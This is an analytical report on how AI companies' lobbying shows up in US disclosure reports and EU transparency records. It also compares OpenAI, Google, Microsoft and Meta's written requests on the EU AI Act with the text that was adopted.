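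The Examiner's running total was just over $5.1 million. Anthropic's own reports for 2024 and 2025 come to about $3.8 million. Legis1 listed three outside firms that had received $1.02 million from the company by the autumn of 2025, and the Examiner's figure for the final quarter exceeds Anthropic's own by another $0.26 million. These three amounts add up to about $5.1 million, so the match with the Examiner's total is unlikely to be a coincidence.

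POGO's figure has no such breakdown, so the explanation is an inference. Companies also amend their reports, and affiliates file separately, but these effects look too small to be the explanation. Anthropic's published total for the second quarter of 2025 changed by only $10,000, and the known case of an affiliate filing separately, at OpenAI, was $150,000.

The error affects the trend as well as the level. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the three companies' own totals rose by about 16 percent, while the totals implied by POGO's percentages rose by about 31 percent. Apparently the companies were giving more work to outside firms, and each dollar they shifted to those firms was counted twice. Anthropic, for example, hired two more firms in November and December 2025. The three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 if the overlap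 was as large a share as in the second. On POGO's number they comfortably outspent Meta that quarter, but on this estimate they did not.

For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One put Alphabet's spending at $5.3 million, while Google reported $3.57 million. Munis (2026) explained in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, including YouTube. Adding these reports is not double counting if each subsidiary reports its own spending, but a comparison should use either the corporate group or the main company throughout. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, Issue One's figures match the companies' own reports, so it evidently did not add reports from outside lobbying firms.

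Trade associations create another overlap. In the quarter when a company pays its membership dues, it has to report the part that funds lobbying, according to Crowell & Moring's *Revised Lobbying Disclosure Guidance Now In Effect* (2010). The association then reports its own lobbying expenses. A total that combines companies and associations, such as Issue One's headline total, may therefore count the dues twice.

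### Why spending does not measure opposition

Even if every figure is right, a company's lobbying spending does not measure its resistance to regulation. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in four of the six quarters for which the table has figures for both, but in June 2026, during its most expensive quarter up to then, it was publicly asking for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases. OpenAI had asked for nothing as specific. In Illinois that spring, Munis reported, Anthropic backed a bill to require safety plans and incident reports, while OpenAI backed a rival bill that would limit developers' liability for disasters.

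Much of Anthropic's lobbying money went to other issues. In early 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and its report for those months lists procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy". Meta's lobbying is broader still. In a single quarter of 2025, its subjects included misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's safety, according to Axios. Since the form gives one total for all subjects, the share spent on AI rules is unknown. Congress.wiki, which ranks clients' issues, divides each filing's amount evenly among the issues it lists.

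A company can also spend little on lobbying and still have a lot of influence. In the second quarter of 2025, Nvidia spent $620,000, about a tenth of what Meta spent, while winning what Axios called major victories in Washington. A company that the administration already supports may not need many lobbyists.

Totals for the whole field are even less informative about which side the lobbying supports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put lobbying firms' earnings from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying on AI that year, many of them for hospitals, media companies, banks and manufacturers. Some of these clients want tougher rules. The record industry supports the NO FAKES Act, which would make companies liable for unauthorised digital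 copies of people's voices and likenesses, and the Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.9 million in one quarter lobbying on subjects that included the bill.

Critics nevertheless often infer a motive from the spending. The Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence, describes lobbying "to stymie regulation" in its profile of Altman, but the subjects it lists for OpenAI's $1.02 million are only headings such as cybersecurity and copyright. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO noted that the companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. Steinhauser may be right about most of the industry, but showing that would take letters, draft amendments or accounts from people who attended the meetings.

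Issue One wrote that, during Senate negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act, Meta tried to insert language that would have given the industry complete immunity from child-safety claims. If true, this account shows a clear lobbying position that Meta's quarterly report would not, because both this effort and an effort to strengthen the bill would appear there as lobbying on children's online safety.

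When a company names bills in its reports, they show which ones it lobbied on in a given quarter, so a researcher knows whose letters to look for and from what period. They can also disprove a company's claim that it did not lobby on a bill. A bill's absence proves little when a report is as general as OpenAI's.

### Work that the reports leave out

The Act's 20 percent condition allows companies to leave their most senior people unnamed in lobbying reports. In June 2026, after Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing of AI models, OpenAI confirmed that Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers from both parties, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI does not have to list him as a lobbyist unless such meetings take up a fifth of his work for the company. The cost of his time belongs in the company's reported total, but readers cannot tell from the form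 that he attended the meetings.

Former officials can also stay out of lobbying reports by advising a company without contacting the government themselves. They may tell the company whom to approach, which argument will work and what a committee chair would accept in return. However many hours this takes, they are not lobbyists under the Act. If nobody at a consultancy contacts the government for the client, the consultancy does not have to register either.

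Some direct communication with government is also exempt. Testimony to a committee and comments in a public docket do not count as lobbying contacts, though both are usually easy to find elsewhere. Written answers to an official's request for specific information are exempt too, and the public may never see them. OpenAI defended its 2022 comments to EU officials by saying that policymakers had asked for them. In Washington, a written reply to such a request could have stayed out of the lobbying reports. The Act also exempts what people say as members of a federal advisory committee. Issue One reports that Zuckerberg and Huang both sit on a White House advisory council on AI. If that council counts as a federal advisory committee, what they say as members is not a lobbying contact.

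Campaigns that urge the public to call their representatives don't count as lobbying under the LDA's definition, according to *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010), although companies that report using a tax-law method have to include them. Anthropic uses Method A, which follows the LDA definition, so its total would not include such a campaign. Method A totals also exclude lobbying of state governments, even though state legislators have written most of the binding rules that now apply to frontier developers in the United States. Election spending is also separate, and much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms.

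## EU Transparency Register and meeting records

In the EU Transparency Register, organisations declare how much they spend on influencing EU law, how many people they employ to do it and which laws they track. Separately, EU officials and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) publish lists of the lobbyists they meet. These lists are more useful for studying a company's lobbying position because they connect the company with a named official on a particular day.

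### Who has to register

The Parliament and the Commission set up a joint register in 2011, and the Council became a full partner in 2021, according to slides by the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025). The current rules come from the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which calls the register mandatory, but the Green MEP Daniel Freund (2026) writes that registration is not legally mandatory. The agreement binds only the three institutions, which promise to make registration a condition for some kinds of access, so a company that lobbies without registering breaks no law.

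The pressure to register depends on whom a company wants to meet. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), while MEPs may still meet anyone. The change greatly increased registrations, with 4,112 organisations joining in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the previous decade.

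The EU defines lobbying more broadly than the US does. Its definition includes meetings, consultation responses, position papers, draft amendments, open letters, commissioned research and publicity campaigns. Like the US, the EU exempts replies to officials' specific requests for facts, data or expertise, but the wording that OpenAI proposed for the AI Act in 2022 would be hard to describe as such a reply.

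### What an entry contains

A company declares its annual lobbying costs as a band, from under €10,000 to €10 million or more. Organisations spending less than €1 million must also disclose their budgets, although Euronews (2025) reported otherwise. The bands are so wide that changes over time are hard to measure. Apple's declared minimum recently rose from €7 million to €8 million, but its real spending could have risen by a few euros or by almost €2 million. Meta is already in the top band, so the register cannot show any further increase.

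Staff numbers are full-time equivalents. The company estimates whether each person spends 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of their working time on lobbying, then adds up the shares, so ten people at 10 percent count as one lobbyist. For example, the defence industry's association says that 18 of its staff lobby for between 10 and 50 percent of their time, and it declares 2.25 full-time equivalents. To produce that total, about 15 of the 18 must be at 10 percent.

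An entry also lists the EU laws and initiatives that the company tries to influence, the associations it belongs to and the consultancies it pays, with a cost range for each. The membership list is particularly useful because it shows which associations may be lobbying for the company under their own names. An entry that lists the AI Act shows that the company lobbied on the law, but not whether it wanted to strengthen or weaken it.

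The register's secretariat can ask for evidence, investigate complaints, remove an entry and bar an organisation from registering again for up to two years, but it cannot impose fines. Removal could hurt a company that needs meetings with the Commission, but a company that declares a false figure can easily avoid it. Under the European Union agreement, the secretariat closes a case that is mainly about inaccurate information if the company corrects the information within 20 working days.

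Outsiders find many of the errors in the register. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about suspicious entries, and the investigation led to changes worth €47.7 million, according to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Only €2.45 million of this came from organisations that had declared too little, and the rest came from reduced or deleted entries.

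The number of doubtful entries has since grown. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), at least 12 of the 175 declarations of €1 million or more looked implausibly high, and a year later the groups rejected 16 of 189. The groups also suspect that some large companies declare too little. Danone, for example, reported a Brussels office and at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists on a budget below €100,000. None of the cases they describe in detail involves an AI company, so the cases are evidence of weak checks rather than of false figures from OpenAI or Meta.

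### The companies' declared costs

The most recent published figures give a fairly clear picture of Meta and Microsoft, and much rougher limits for the others.

| Company | Declared annual cost | Date of figure | Financial year it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more | May 2026 | 2025 |
| Microsoft | €7 million to €7.99 million | May 2026 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Google | between €2 million and €4.99 million | October 2025 | 2024 |
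| OpenAI | below €2.25 million | October 2025 | 2024 |
| Anthropic | below €2.25 million | October 2025 | 2024 |
| Mistral | below €2.25 million | October 2025 | 2024 |

The figures for Meta and Microsoft come from LobbyControl. It also reports that Google's declared budget rose by €1 million in the year to May 2026, so the range for Google in the table may be out of date.

The limits for the other four companies are inferences from the groups' October 2025 study. Euronews (2025) listed the ten biggest technology spenders, which included Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or the French developer Mistral. According to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*, the companies below the top four declared between €2 million and €4.5 million. Google must have declared spending in that range, and the three AI developers could not have declared spending above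 its lowest band. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, names all three as recent arrivals in Brussels whose spending added to the total, but does not give their individual spending.

The figures in the EU register are estimates, and they cover different periods. Each figure covers the last financial year the company had closed when it updated its entry. Companies must update at least once a year but can choose the date, so a figure in the register in May 2026 could still cover 2024. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figure covers a different twelve months from Meta's. By October 2025 the US reports covered lobbying up to September, while many EU entries still covered the year before.

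The official website does not keep old entries, but LobbyFacts, a database that the two campaign groups run, has copies going back to 2012. LobbyFacts copies the register every day, but lobbyists often update their entries only once a year, according to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025).

### Who met whom

The Commission discloses the meetings that Commissioners (the politicians who lead it), their advisers and senior officials hold with lobbyists. Under the December 2024 rules, officials must also publish minutes. MEPs and their assistants must disclose their meetings too. By late April 2026, Kergueno had counted 27,523 Commission meetings since December 2024 and 63,518 Parliament meetings since June 2024. The Commission had already logged more meetings than in its previous five-year term, but much of the increase comes from the stricter rules and may not mean more lobbying.

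The lists show researchers which commissioners Mistral met and when. In *Meetings with Mistral AI*, a request for documents, Pouré named three meetings from 2025: with the industry commissioner Stéphane Séjourné on 21 March, the consumer protection commissioner Michael McGrath on 10 October and the research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva on 16 October. A US lobbying report would not contain these details. But Pouré had to ask for the minutes, emails and background papers to find out what Mistral had said.

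The lists leave out a good deal:

- They record meetings, so an email with a proposed amendment does not appear.
- The European Union agreement exempts spontaneous, private and social meetings.
- The Commission's rules cover its managers but not most of the staff below them, who do much of the drafting. In 2021 the Parliament had regretted that the agreement covered only the most senior staff, as Parltrack records, and the Commission has since gone some way to meet that complaint.
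- Only slightly more than half of MEPs use a lobbyist's official name from the register, so a search for one company can miss meetings.

The register lists Google as an Irish organisation and Meta under the name of its Irish subsidiary, so a search by country would count both as European.

The biggest omission is lobbying of the Council. Most lobbying of its member governments takes place in national capitals or at each country's office in Brussels. The agreement lets governments decide whether those offices require lobbyists to register. Kergueno (2019) found in *Silicon Ireland* that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple tended to lobby in Ireland to influence decisions in Brussels.

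National registers fill part of the gap. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has been in Germany's register since April 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). OpenAI's return on Lobbying.ie, Ireland's lobbying register, includes a visit to its San Francisco headquarters by a delegation led by the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris. A researcher would have to search these registers country by country, but not every country has one, and their rules differ.

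The EU's meeting lists leave out lobbying of national governments, and this omission may matter most for Mistral. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) cites the political scientist Charles Thibout on the close ties between Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. If Mistral asked the French government to oppose a legal obligation in the Council, the lists would not show it. A low number of meetings in Brussels is therefore weak evidence that a company with good access to its own government lobbied little.

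### What the campaign groups counted

In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published the most widely quoted figure for technology lobbying in Brussels, €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains that they added up the lowest value of the spending band reported by each digital company and association in the register. For those in the lowest band, they used the midpoint, €5,000.

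Most of the growth in spending since 2023 comes from an increase in the number of registered organisations. Marinescu (2025), in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, reports that 733 digital organisations were in the register, up from 565 two years earlier. Average spending per organisation therefore rose only from about €200,000 to €206,000. Some of the newcomers may have lobbied for years and registered only when the Commission began to insist on it.

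In their June 2026 study, the groups counted only organisations that plausibly declared €1 million or more, and found 23 in the technology sector with a combined €73 million. The number of such organisations had not grown since 2020, but their spending had risen by 58 percent. Daniel Freund wrote that technology lobbying "rose to €73 million". That figure covers a different set of organisations from the €151 million total, so the gap between them does not show a fall in spending.

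The June study left out consultancies and law firms to avoid counting the same money twice, a precaution that some of the US totals lacked. It still included both trade associations and their members, so it may have counted membership fees twice.

The groups also counted 146 meetings between large technology companies and senior Commission staff in the first half of 2025, and 232 with MEPs, or about three meetings per working day in total. AI was the subject the companies lobbied on most, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Amazon met the Commission most often, and Meta had the most meetings with MEPs. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* notes that AI rules and the Code of Practice were often on the agenda.

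A later count over a longer period, in *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026), found that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had held 458 meetings with 206 MEPs since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Leading US technology companies averaged 44.5 meetings with MEPs a month, up from 37.1 at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The earlier average may be low because it starts in July 2024, when a newly elected Parliament was setting up its committees and about to break for the summer.

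Both campaign groups want a legally binding register, penalties for false declarations and less access for industry. This is a reason to check their method, but the companies declared the spending figures themselves, and the groups used the lowest value in each band, so the totals are cautious. The groups' claims about what the money was for need other evidence, because the register does not record the purpose of the spending. LobbyControl, for example, writes that the technology industry uses its €73 million to oppose strong digital rights rules. TechCentral.ie (2025) reports the industry's response that lobbying helps lawmakers understand complex technology.

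Von Eynern and Schnock, in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, think that rising spending probably helped the industry get its demands into the Digital Omnibus. The timing fits, but the spending totals also cover lobbying on telecommunications, consumer law and many other subjects. Comparing the companies' written requests with the Commission's text would be a better test.

### Compared with the US reports

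| Field | US quarterly report | EU register and meeting lists |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Agreement between the institutions |
| How often | Every quarter | Register at least once a year; meetings separately |
| Spending | Estimate to the nearest $10,000 | A band, with no upper limit above €10 million |
| Activities in the total | Contacts with federal officials and preparation for them, under Method A | Also campaigns, consultation responses and open letters |
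| Staff | Names of lobbyists, but not their hours | Full-time equivalents; names of a few managers and of people with Parliament passes |
| Laws | Issues, with bill numbers where practicable | Laws and policies that the organisation tries to influence |
| Trade associations | No general list of memberships | List of memberships |
| Outside firms | Each firm reports its income from the client | Client and firm both declare a band |
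| People met | Only the chamber or agency | Named Commissioner, official or MEP |
| Date of contact | Only the quarter | Day of the meeting |
| Subject of each contact | Not given | Usually a short description |
| Side the company took | Not required | Not required |

The US reports are better for tracking spending over time. They showed the rapid growth in Anthropic's spending within months, while a similar rise in Brussels could take more than a year to appear in the register.

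The EU meeting lists help researchers find out what a company asked for, even though they don't record the requests themselves. Researchers can use a meeting's date to check which draft of a law was under discussion and what the company was saying publicly that month. If they also have the official's name and the subject, they can ask the Commission for the papers from that meeting.

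## Documents released on request: the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2024

People in the EU can ask the Commission for its notes of meetings with companies and the papers companies send to its officials. Unlike the registers, these documents often show what a company wanted from a law. In its September 2022 white paper, for example, OpenAI quoted the clauses of the AI Act that it disliked and proposed replacement wording.

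### How the requests work

An EU regulation from 2001 gives every EU citizen and resident the right to request documents from the Commission. Applicants must describe the documents they want but don't have to give a reason, and the Commission has 15 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional cases. If a company wrote the document, officials usually consult the company before deciding whether to release it. Officials can refuse a request, or black out passages, to protect personal data, commercial interests or a decision the Commission has not yet taken. An applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider, and after that can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

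Officials can only release what they wrote down or kept. The released copy of OpenAI's white paper carries a Commission file reference dated 11 May 2023, eight months after the company sent the paper, so officials may have filed it only when someone requested it.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) points out that these requests can't be used to find out what lobbyists told individual MEPs. National governments answer requests under their own laws. Much of the evidence about lobbying in the Council comes from Sweden, whose officials released papers that companies had sent to member states. Journalists and campaigners choose which documents to request and which passages to quote. But readers can check the quotations, because TIME published the white paper in full and Corporate Europe Observatory published the Swedish papers in full.

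### What OpenAI asked for and what Parliament adopted

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's note of the meeting, which Perrigo quoted, the employees worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk and that more systems would be classed that way by default. An anonymous Commission source told Perrigo that officials left the meeting thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation". The same source said the OpenAI employees described their efforts to reduce risks but did not explicitly ask for lighter rules in return.

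OpenAI became much more specific in September, when it sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper that praised the Act's aims and asked for changes to particular clauses. Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Comparing the white paper with Parliament's version shows which requests matched the outcome.

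OpenAI's main concern was a Council draft of 15 June 2022, written by France, that put duties on providers of general-purpose systems. A provider could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, but not if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI thought it qualified for this exemption, but it objected to the misuse condition because a company that looked for misuse would find some and lose the exemption, while one that never looked would keep it. It proposed replacing the condition with a requirement to assess the possibility of misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it.

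The objection was a good one, because the draft did give providers a reason to stay ignorant of misuse. But under OpenAI's wording, a provider could know about serious misuse and still keep its exemption, as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable". OpenAI also said that it already reviewed possible misuse and took measures against it, so it would have had to change little to meet the new conditions.

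Parliament's text contained neither version. It did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, but it created separate duties for providers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. These providers would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy
- involve independent experts in evaluating the model
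- check their training data for bias and document how the model works
- register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative models would also have to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label but would still be regulated. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the separate category.

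The white paper's second request was to keep two kinds of system off the high-risk list. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two MEPs leading the work in the European Parliament, had added them in their *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022). The first kind was intended to write complex text, such as news articles or novels, with limited human input, that a reader would wrongly take for human writing. The second was for making deepfake audio or video of real people. Because such systems could deceive people, Benifei and Tudorache wanted them to meet the high-risk requirements as well as the rules on labelling AI content. OpenAI asked them to rely on labelling instead, strengthened if necessary by measures such as watermarks.

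OpenAI warned that the addition could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E "inherently high-risk", because both were theoretically capable of producing such content. This probably overstated the problem. When OpenAI quoted the clause on text, it left out words about intended use, limited human input and complexity that made the clause narrower. The clause on deepfakes covered audio and video but did not mention still images, so it probably would not have applied to DALL·E. Parliament's final list of high-risk uses did not include either kind of system.

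OpenAI also wanted to update its systems for safety reasons without delay. Under the Commission's original proposal, a high-risk system needed a new conformity assessment (a formal check that it meets the requirements) after every "substantial modification". OpenAI asked for an exemption for changes that reduce risk, such as updates to keep up with new forms of hate speech, unless the provider could reasonably expect the change to cause harm. If harm appeared later, the provider would have to undo the change and have it assessed before using it again. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that these assessments might not apply to general-purpose providers like itself.

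Parliament's text only partly matched OpenAI's proposal. It limited new assessments mainly to unplanned changes that could create serious new risks. An explanatory passage also exempted security updates if they were not substantial modifications, a nearly circular condition. Parliament did not adopt OpenAI's broader exemption for safety changes or its proposed duty to undo harmful ones.

OpenAI's last main request was about schools and jobs. The Commission had listed systems for assessing students and recruiting staff as high-risk, and its examples of recruitment included advertising vacancies. OpenAI feared this would cover a tool that helps someone draft a job description or exam questions, so it asked for the list to cover only systems that make decisions about people or evaluate their performance.

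Parliament replaced "advertising vacancies" with placing targeted job advertisements, which seems to exclude help with drafting advertisements. It kept the wording on assessing students almost unchanged and added software that monitors tests for cheating. For decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal, it covered systems that "materially influence" the decision as well as those that make it, which was broader than OpenAI's wording.

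More important for OpenAI, Parliament added a general condition that a system on the list would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that this kind of exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

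### Why a match does not prove influence

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, read the white paper for TIME and concluded, "They got what they asked for." Her conclusion is fair for the addition on human-like content, but much less so for safety updates. It does not show that Parliament made the changes because OpenAI had asked for them.

The timing makes a direct effect of the white paper less likely. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent the paper, Benifei and Tudorache were still proposing to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. They dropped the proposal between March and June. By then the conservative MEP Axel Voss had objected that it would make many harmless activities high-risk, and lobbying had intensified. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI in March alone, including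 four each with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI may have influenced the change in these meetings, but no released notes show what it said. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, recalled that the company assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe and asked for "flexibility".

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is another possible explanation. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Legislators had designed the Act around particular uses of AI, but ChatGPT had no single use. They could have created a new category for general-purpose models without any company suggesting it.

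Others had made similar proposals before OpenAI. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) records that MEPs had to file their amendments by June 2022. In one amendment, the liberal Renew group wanted the original providers of general-purpose systems to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In August, Brookings (2022), an American think tank, criticised one of the Council's proposals on general-purpose AI.

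OpenAI also made a smaller request in the white paper, supporting a power for the Commission to remove systems from the high-risk list. Parliament's text included that power, but the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, had proposed it in July 2022, two months before OpenAI's white paper. The match between the white paper and Parliament's text is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI influenced the text.

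Unusual wording from a company's paper would be better evidence of influence if it also appeared in the law. OpenAI's proposed three-part exemption for general-purpose systems was distinctive enough to trace in this way, but Parliament did not use it.

### OpenAI's reply and its statements in 2023

OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views. This may well be true, since its staff had asked at the June meeting how they could help. That would explain why the company wrote to officials, but would not change what it requested.

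A stronger point in OpenAI's favour is that the white paper predates Altman's Senate testimony. Later accounts sometimes misdate the paper. In a 2025 summary of company lobbying, the Future of Life Institute cites the TIME article for the claim that OpenAI lobbied in 2023 against strict duties for models "like GPT-4", but the white paper was from 2022 and dealt with GPT-3. The later date makes it look as if OpenAI was asking for licences in Washington while fighting the high-risk label in Brussels.

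OpenAI met the Commission closer to the Senate hearing, on 31 March 2023, to demonstrate ChatGPT's safety features. Its staff stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which means releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it. They also said instructions could make the model refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had already found ways around such refusals. Judging by the parts of the Commission's note that he quoted, OpenAI seems to have used the meeting to promote its approach to safety and made no request about a particular clause.

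The clearest evidence of OpenAI's position that spring was a public statement. Altman warned in May that the company might leave the EU, though he soon withdrew the warning. It was part of OpenAI's stated position, but it also put pressure on MEPs a few weeks before their vote.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google made the same case two months before OpenAI. In a paper of 11 July 2022, it told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their providers would find some of the requirements difficult or impossible to meet. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, had made the same argument at a public event in April, according to Schyns. Google's public and private positions therefore matched. In an open letter to the Czech government, Microsoft said it saw no need for the Act to have a section on general-purpose AI.

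Microsoft's statements in 2023 are harder to reconcile. In March, according to the minutes, it told the Commission that regulation should focus on the risk of applications "and not on the technology". Van Sparrentak recalled that members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments that month. In May, Microsoft publicly proposed licences for highly capable models, which would regulate the technology itself. That autumn, in a paper for member states, it asked them to remove references to independent experts from the duties for foundation models and to exempt models not on the market. But its licensing proposal would have required developers to notify the government before large training runs, long before a model reaches the market.

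Microsoft has a partial defence, because it wrote the licensing proposal mainly for the United States and limited it to the most capable models, while Parliament's duties covered all foundation models. On 13 October it asked the EU to regulate only the most capable models, which was closer to its May proposal. Even so, Microsoft's record is better evidence of a gap between public statements and lobbying than OpenAI's white paper, because Microsoft's statements came within a few months of one another and concerned similar duties.

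Corporate Europe Observatory thinks Microsoft's October paper shows inside knowledge of the negotiations. Four days after the date on the paper, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for very capable models. Microsoft may have been tipped off, but it did not need to be to come up with the idea. Google had already asked in early September for rules that focused on the most capable models in high-risk uses. Google urged negotiators to reject the tier, which would have applied to these models however they were used, and compared it to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it.

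Meta sent member states a 134-page table modelled on the negotiators' working document. Three columns gave the Commission, Parliament and Council versions of the Act. Meta used the fourth column, where the negotiators would put their compromise, to propose its own wording for dozens of articles and paragraphs, with its reasons. The table is close to ideal evidence of Meta's lobbying position because it connects every request with a clause.

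Google, Meta and Microsoft all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome". Google and Meta objected to reporting on environmental impact, and Microsoft wanted to limit that reporting to energy efficiency. Google and Microsoft also wanted transparency rules to cover only deepfakes, or only images, audio and video, which would have excluded text written by chatbots.

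The Future of Life Institute found no public information about Anthropic's lobbying on the Act. The company may have lobbied little, or nobody may have requested the relevant documents.

### France, Germany and their AI companies

In late 2023 the main resistance to rules for foundation models came from European governments. France had high hopes for Mistral, which started in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter that 150 European companies signed. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, the signatories claimed the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

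Germany had a similar interest in Aleph Alpha, a language-model developer that had recently raised $500 million. In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss cooperation on AI. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that would include general-purpose AI. In the negotiations that followed, the three governments reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

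Mistral had close ties to President Macron, and Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* blames those ties for almost defeating the whole Act. The evidence that they caused the French position is weak. Corporate Europe Observatory's account relies on public statements, press reports and an anonymous source, and it quotes no private requests from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The French government also had its own reasons to oppose the rules, since it wanted a European competitor to ChatGPT. Cédric O made his case openly, so his part is not an example of saying one thing in public and another in private.

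### The duties in the final Act

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and the European Parliament (2024) adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024. As adopted, the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to:

1. keep technical documentation for the authorities
2. give information about the model to companies that build on it
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
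4. publish a summary of the content used to train the model

Providers of open-source models do not have to meet the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, with the power to fine following a year later.

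Technology companies had mixed success in weakening key duties for general-purpose AI, although Corporate Europe Observatory says in *Coded for Privileged Access* that they succeeded.

| What companies asked for | Who asked | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| No high-risk status by default for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | No such status, but separate duties for providers |
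| No mandatory role for independent experts | Microsoft | Providers can test their own models; the Commission can appoint outside experts |
| Little or no environmental reporting | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Only energy use, as part of the technical documentation |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Basic duties for all models, heavier ones for the most capable |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google | A special tier for models with systemic risk |
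| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | A public summary of training content |
| No transparency rules for chatbot text | Google, Microsoft | Chatbots must tell people that they are AI, and providers must mark generated text |

The final Act requires much less of providers whose models fall below the systemic-risk threshold than Parliament's version of June 2023 did. These providers no longer have to identify and reduce risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy. For models above the threshold, the Act keeps the duty to reduce risks and adds a duty to report serious incidents. The companies clearly lost on training data, which the Act requires them to summarize publicly. OpenAI says in its customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, that it now publishes these summaries.

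## The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act gives few details on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. Those details are in the Code of Practice, which a group of experts wrote between September 2024 and July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. During the drafting, companies commented on the text and met the experts in workshops, and some threatened not to sign. Later in 2025, companies and their trade associations asked the Commission to change the Act itself, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November.

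### Who had access to the drafters

The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code and let about 1,000 participants give feedback, according to Euronews. Companies that develop large models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigated the process with LobbyControl, counted 15 US companies on the reported list of invitations, nearly half of the total. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic.

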